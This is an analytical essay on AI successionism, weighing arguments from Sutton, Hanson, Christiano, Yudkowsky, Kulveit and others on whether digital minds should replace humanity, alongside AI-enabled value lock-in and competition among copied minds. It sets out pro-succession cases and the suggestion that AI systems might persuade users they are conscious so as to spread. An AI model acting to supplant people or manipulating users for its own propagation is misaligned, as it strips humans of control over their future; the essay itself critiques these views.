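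Patient minds also aren't necessarily good. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, points out that egoists who expect to live for billions of years would have as much reason to plan ahead as altruists. He accepts that patient altruists might survive but expects them to remain a minority. Much of today's kindness comes from emotions rather than long-term plans, and he thinks selection might remove those emotions.

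Fanatics can be patient too. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, uses the replicator equation to show what might happen:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that holds a given set of values, fᵢ is the rate at which those values spread, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share grows whenever its values spread faster than average. In one of Crawford's examples, people with good long-term values start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2% but spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The group with good long-term values grows to just over 20%, then shrinks as the fanatics take over.

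Crawford admits that one fanatical group probably wouldn't keep spreading faster than everyone else forever. In another example, people with good long-term values start at 5% and always spread at a rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups share the other 95%. At any time, one fanatical group spreads at 2 and the other nine at 0.8, but which group is fastest changes. The people with good long-term values can still overtake all ten groups because they never have a bad period. The rates in these examples are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

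Crawford also objects that careful altruists may avoid drastic actions that less scrupulous people would take, because they are more likely to worry about unforeseen consequences and about whether their own values are right. People who care little about the distant future can also change it without trying to. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to take the United States out of the Paris climate agreement.

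Christiano's argument still shows that competition need not make everyone selfish, because good values can survive if the minds that hold them are patient and can eventually stop competing. But it gives no reason to expect good values to spread if they start out rare.

### The danger of succeeding

Anyone who could stop values from changing could also make a mistake permanent. Values change today partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi, drawing on Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), explains how advanced AI could remove this source of change. AI systems would not have to age. They could store detailed descriptions of a government's values without copying errors, and anyone in charge could reset a system that had drifted. A government run by such systems might keep the same goals indefinitely.

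Bostrom accepts that a singleton could become a permanent worldwide tyranny. Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a global totalitarian state would be more stable than any earlier one, because nobody could compare it with life elsewhere. It could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind a rival. Shulman's clans would make such a tyranny worse, since they could provide an incorruptible police officer for every citizen.

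A well-meaning government could go wrong too. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that people with enough time and excellent AI advice would agree about what is good and act on it, though several readers of their drafts thought that even a dictator might do so. People now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone had plenty of both, they would have to decide what to use them for, and people who start with slightly different values might end up wanting very different worlds.

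They also warn against relying on past moral progress as a guide to the future. Oppressed groups won many of their rights by protesting and persuading others, but engineers could design digital minds that never complain, even if they are mistreated. Selection for docile workers could have the same result. A permanent government might then preserve a terrible injustice because none of its victims objected.

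MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a very good future is for groups that only partly agree to trade and compromise. That is a reason to prefer a singleton with many centres of power, or a treaty that controls only the most dangerous kinds of competition, over a government with one detailed vision of the good. Bostrom's singleton could be fairly minimal, enforcing a few basic rules and leaving people free to experiment.

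If a tyranny would be about as bad as the outcome of unrestrained competition, a singleton is worth the risk only if it is less likely than competition to go badly. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either probability, and Bostrom doesn't claim that competition will end badly. Waiting would give people time to learn more, and forming a singleton too early might make our mistakes permanent. But selection among quickly copied minds could transform the population within a few years, and a singleton formed after that would be controlled by whichever minds had won.

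## Should people welcome digital minds as their successors?

Some people would count it as a success if digital minds took over from humanity. Critics call this view successionism, and it can involve any of three claims:

1. Digital minds will probably replace people.
2. Replacement would be acceptable.
3. People should help to bring it about.

None of these follows from the one before it. A woman of 90 may expect to die soon, and be at peace with that, without wanting anyone to hasten it. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit complains that successionists blur a similar distinction. When challenged, they defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, but then argue as if the kind we are likely to get would be good.

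### Mind children

Moravec was less alarmed than many by machines taking over, because he regarded them as our "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson goes further and calls AI systems "literally our descendants". He defines your genes as whatever parts of you shape your behaviour and that of your descendants, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. People are now teaching AI systems to value friendship, music and law, and those systems will tend to pass these values on to the ones they build. Hanson compares fighting them because they seem strange to fighting your own grandchildren.

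Hanson defines "descendant" so broadly that a teacher with no children could have thousands. He also writes that natural selection "does not approve" of people who favour their own generation over later ones, but selection doesn't approve or disapprove of anything. The winners of selection can be very fit and still have no value, like the unconscious modules in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario.

Hanson's argument about changing values is better. In a 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion", he points out that parents have always faced having children who are more powerful than they are and want different things. He thinks it matters little whether those children are machines or meat. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he adds that each human generation is free to change its culture once it grows up, yet many people are horrified by the idea of digital minds having the same freedom. To him,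 keeping them servile and tied to today's culture looks a lot like slavery. Most of us are glad that our ancestors couldn't fix our values permanently, since many of them would have been appalled by religious tolerance or votes for women.

But human generations have all had human brains. One reader of the 2012 comment objects that disagreements about which god to worship are trivial next to a disagreement about whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computer hardware. A reader of Hanson's later post imagines showing the modern world to a Stone Age hunter-gatherer. The hunter-gatherer would understand little of it, but he would recognise families, love and beauty, and might feel he could care about this future. He would not feel that way about a planet of empty houses kept spotless by machines whose only goal was to clean.

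Hanson tends to answer such examples by finding the same motive in people. In an exchange in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, someone worries about AI systems that just want to make profit, and Hanson replies that people already want to make profit. But people usually want profit so that they can pay for something else.

The charge of slavery seems fair when somebody coerces or alters an existing mind, but less clearly so when a designer chooses what a new mind will want. The reader with the spotless houses doesn't think it would be slavery to let a person who naturally loved cleaning work for almost nothing, but is less sure that anyone should create such a person on purpose.

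### The next stage of the universe

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks succession is inevitable. He gives four reasons in Patel's 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*.

1. Nobody runs the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
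4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The successors could be AI systems or people enhanced by AI. Sutton accepts that some versions would be bad, but encourages people to think positively. He describes the universe as moving through four stages, from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and then to designed things. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and redesign one another. He says we can choose whether to be horrified by them or to celebrate them as offspring. In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he writes that if AI is the inevitable next step, it should be "embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

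That last step doesn't follow. Sutton's four reasons support only the claim that replacement is likely, and an event can be likely without being a reason for pride, as with the Sun eventually making the Earth uninhabitable. His contrast between copying and design is also doubtful, since engineers don't fully understand the AI systems they train, and selection could still act on copies of designed minds.

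Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, accepted the four reasons but replied that kinship isn't much comfort, since the Nazis were human and we would be very worried about handing power to a generation of them. He suggested treating AI systems as sensible parents treat children, trying to make them honest and decent without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach them, and added the condition that change be voluntary rather than imposed on people.

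Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast The Trajectory, makes the third claim, though only about some successors. He thinks the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. His two main conditions are that it be conscious and that it keep expanding what it can do and experience, as life on Earth has done. The first condition would exclude Bostrom's unconscious outsourcers, but nobody knows how to test for consciousness, and a cruel mind could meet both conditions. Faggella also imagines successors as far above people as people are above rodents, which is worrying given how people treat rodents.

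### Is value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of AI, thinks almost any successor would fail such a test unless people had deliberately given it their values in detail. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he argues that human values have many parts and that losing one can ruin everything. A mind with all our values except boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. He compares this to dialling a ten-digit phone number with one digit wrong, which doesn't connect you to somebody 90% like the person you wanted.

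A toy calculation shows what he is assuming. Score a future from 0 to 1 on each of ten things people value.

| | Average of the scores | Product of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nine perfect, one missing entirely | 0.90 | 0 |
| All ten at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

If the parts of value add up, a successor that gets most of them right is nearly as good as possible. If they multiply, even small errors greatly reduce the total, and one large error wipes out nearly all of it. Both views seem partly right. A world without sport would still be good, but a world without consciousness probably wouldn't be, whatever else it had.

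In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue, by Hanson's paraphrase, that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained tells you little about what it will want in new circumstances. Hanson (2025) objects in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that this reasoning would condemn any change at all. Human history seems to support him, since people left the conditions they evolved in, took up contraception and city life, and still have lives worth living. But we are judging that result by the values we ended up with, and the cleaning machines would likewise judge their own result by the values they ended up with.

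In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett traces the pessimists' view largely to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, which he thinks is the wrong picture of AI. Real systems learn from human writing, so their goals are unlikely to be random, and he thinks they might well be conscious. This is a good reason to doubt that their values would be worthless, but a weaker reason to expect good values after the systems have redesigned themselves hundreds of times.

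### When would an unaligned AI be a good successor?

Christiano (2018), in *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?*, tries to find a position between these two. He defines an aligned AI as one that tries to do what people want. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be nearly as good as an aligned AI.

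When pressed for a number, he guessed that unaligned AI systems flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25% of the value people lost by failing to align them. He added that if he thought about it more, his estimate could fall to zero or rise above 90%.

Christiano distinguishes between an AI system whose welfare matters and one whose goals are good. A conscious system that cared only about some accounting figure would deserve kind treatment, but that is no reason to give it control of the galaxies. He worries that compassionate people will confuse the two, because they tend to compare AI systems to children when it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies. He asks whether we should be happy to see an automated PepsiCo spread through the universe maximising profit. Its makers could also design it to seem more human than humans do, so that anyone who objected would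 look like a monster.

He does think some unaligned systems would be good successors. His example, which he calls implausible, is to simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation, test whether its members would be kind to others in our position, and hand over to them only if they would. Nobody would have programmed these beings to serve us, but they would have a history much like ours. One commenter objects that they would be good successors only because they happened to share our values. That seems right, and it suggests that we should ask how far a successor must share our values rather than whether it would obey us.

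Even so, Christiano wants a good successor only as a backup, in case alignment proves too hard. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) take a similar view in *Human Extinction and AI*. They hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it, but that an AI successor might pass on some of what mattered if something like an incurable virus were about to end humanity anyway.

Digital minds might also not need to replace people at all. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) starts from a society that humans and digital minds share. In an earlier paper, Bostrom and Shulman compared three options: giving all resources to people, giving them all to digital minds that benefit far more from each unit, and giving people 0.01% and digital minds the rest. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, the third option is 99.99% as good as the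 second. It could also be very good for people, if digital minds made the world rich enough. The case for digital minds having most of the universe is therefore not a case for getting rid of people, although people would still have to trust digital minds to leave them their share.

### Do uploads have a better claim than AI systems?

An upload would start with human boredom, humour and love, so it would initially pass Yudkowsky's test. On functionalist theories, a faithful upload would be conscious, but it is unclear whether many AI systems are. An upload might also have a husband or children who wanted it to have rights. A person who chose to upload and survived the process would not have been replaced.

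Uploads could still be bad successors. They would bring human cruelty and ambition with them, and an upload of a dictator would be a worse ruler than a gentle AI system. Uploads start with a stronger claim than AI systems because we know more about what they would value, but they keep that advantage only while we can still predict their values. If selection and editing removed the love of music and then honesty from a lineage of uploads, its human ancestry would matter little, and an AI system that had both would be the better successor.

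### Prejudice or attachment?

In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being a "speciesist" for wanting to protect people from digital successors. The accusation would be fair against someone who ignored a digital mind's pain because the mind ran on silicon. But Bostrom thinks running on silicon makes no fundamental moral difference, and Christiano points out that both sides can want the universe to eventually be full of valuable AI systems.

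People can want humanity to continue without thinking that humans are better than anything else. A father can save his own daughter from a fire before another child while knowing that the other child is cleverer. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and he thought a person could reasonably just side with the humans.

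This kind of attachment seems to reach well beyond our own families. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Future Generations*, Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard discuss Samuel Scheffler's idea that people would lose interest in most of what they do if they knew they were the last generation. Callard finds this more horrifying than her own death, and Hanson agrees. Digital successors might relieve some of the horror by carrying on our science and music, but they would do less for a doctor who hoped to cure future patients.

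Although the father may save his daughter first, he may not poison the neighbours' children to help her get ahead. Similarly, attachment to humanity can justify declining to create successors, but not mistreating digital minds that already exist.

### Consent, and what people say they want

Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would need force or trickery. Sutton wants the change to be voluntary, which leads to a similar conclusion. If 99.9% of eight billion people agreed to make way for digital minds, eight million would still refuse. A voluntary succession would have to leave them alone, so it would be closer to coexistence than to replacement.

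Pollsters have asked many people whether AI will destroy or overpower humanity, but apparently not whether they would accept digital successors. The most closely related poll results follow.

- *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers 2,778 AI researchers, surveyed in 2023. Some of them gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%.
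- In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% of roughly 1,100 American adults surveyed in 2023 agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", though 57.2% also agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems.
- In a YouGov poll of Americans for Yahoo in late October 2025, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*.
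- Public First found that 23% of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and that 44% hadn't known leading AI companies were trying.

The first three questions measure expectations, so a researcher who hopes for a worthy successor and one who dreads it could both answer 5%. The wording also combines extinction with losing power, which successionists would want to separate. Public First's question comes closest to measuring approval, but someone could support superintelligence because they expect it to cure diseases and obey people. Still, it seems safe to say that the public hasn't agreed to be replaced.

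### Why the idea might spread anyway

Kulveit suggests why successionism might spread whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic but also want to think of themselves as good, and this conflict is uncomfortable. Believing that replacement is noble or inevitable removes the discomfort and lets them see themselves as heroes, so they are likely to adopt the belief and pass it on. AI systems could spread it too, because those that persuade users they are conscious and need protecting may get more users and more copies.

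Readers of the essay objected that explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false. One noted that Tyler Cowen has similarly suggested that people who fear AI may enjoy feeling that they know a momentous secret. Kulveit replied that his explanation is needed because the arguments for successionism are poor and almost no philosophers accept them. His account therefore depends on a separate case against successionism, which he gives only briefly. I think it is most useful as a warning to AI developers, who should be more suspicious than other people of a philosophy that justifies their work.

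### Can people wait?

Hardly anyone in this debate insists on biological brains for their own sake. Participants disagree about how much doubt we should accept over whether digital minds are conscious, how far values can change before a future stops being worth having, and whether any likely route to succession would be voluntary. More time would help with all three questions, so it matters a great deal whether people can delay succession.

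Christiano prefers aligned AI mainly because it would keep the choice open. People could still hand over to successors in a century, but they could not reverse the decision once they had done so. Suppose handing over today has an 80% chance of going well, a century of study would raise this to 90%, and failure is worth nothing. Waiting is then better as long as the chance of some other disaster in the meantime is below about 11% (1 − 0.8/0.9).

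Hanson thinks waiting has its own downside. He expects falling populations to bring innovation to a long halt in about 70 years, after which fast-growing groups such as the Amish would gradually take over. Digital minds that multiply and compete could restart what he considers healthy cultural evolution. He also thought they would most likely not arrive within those 70 years, but the AI progress of 2026 makes that prediction look doubtful. A halt in innovation also wouldn't mean extinction, so the descendants of the Amish could still build successors later if they wanted to.

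Sutton's first reason is a more serious obstacle. If nobody runs the world, nobody can make everyone wait, and a careless company or country may choose humanity's successors while careful ones hold back. That is a reason to seek an agreement before anyone can make that choice.
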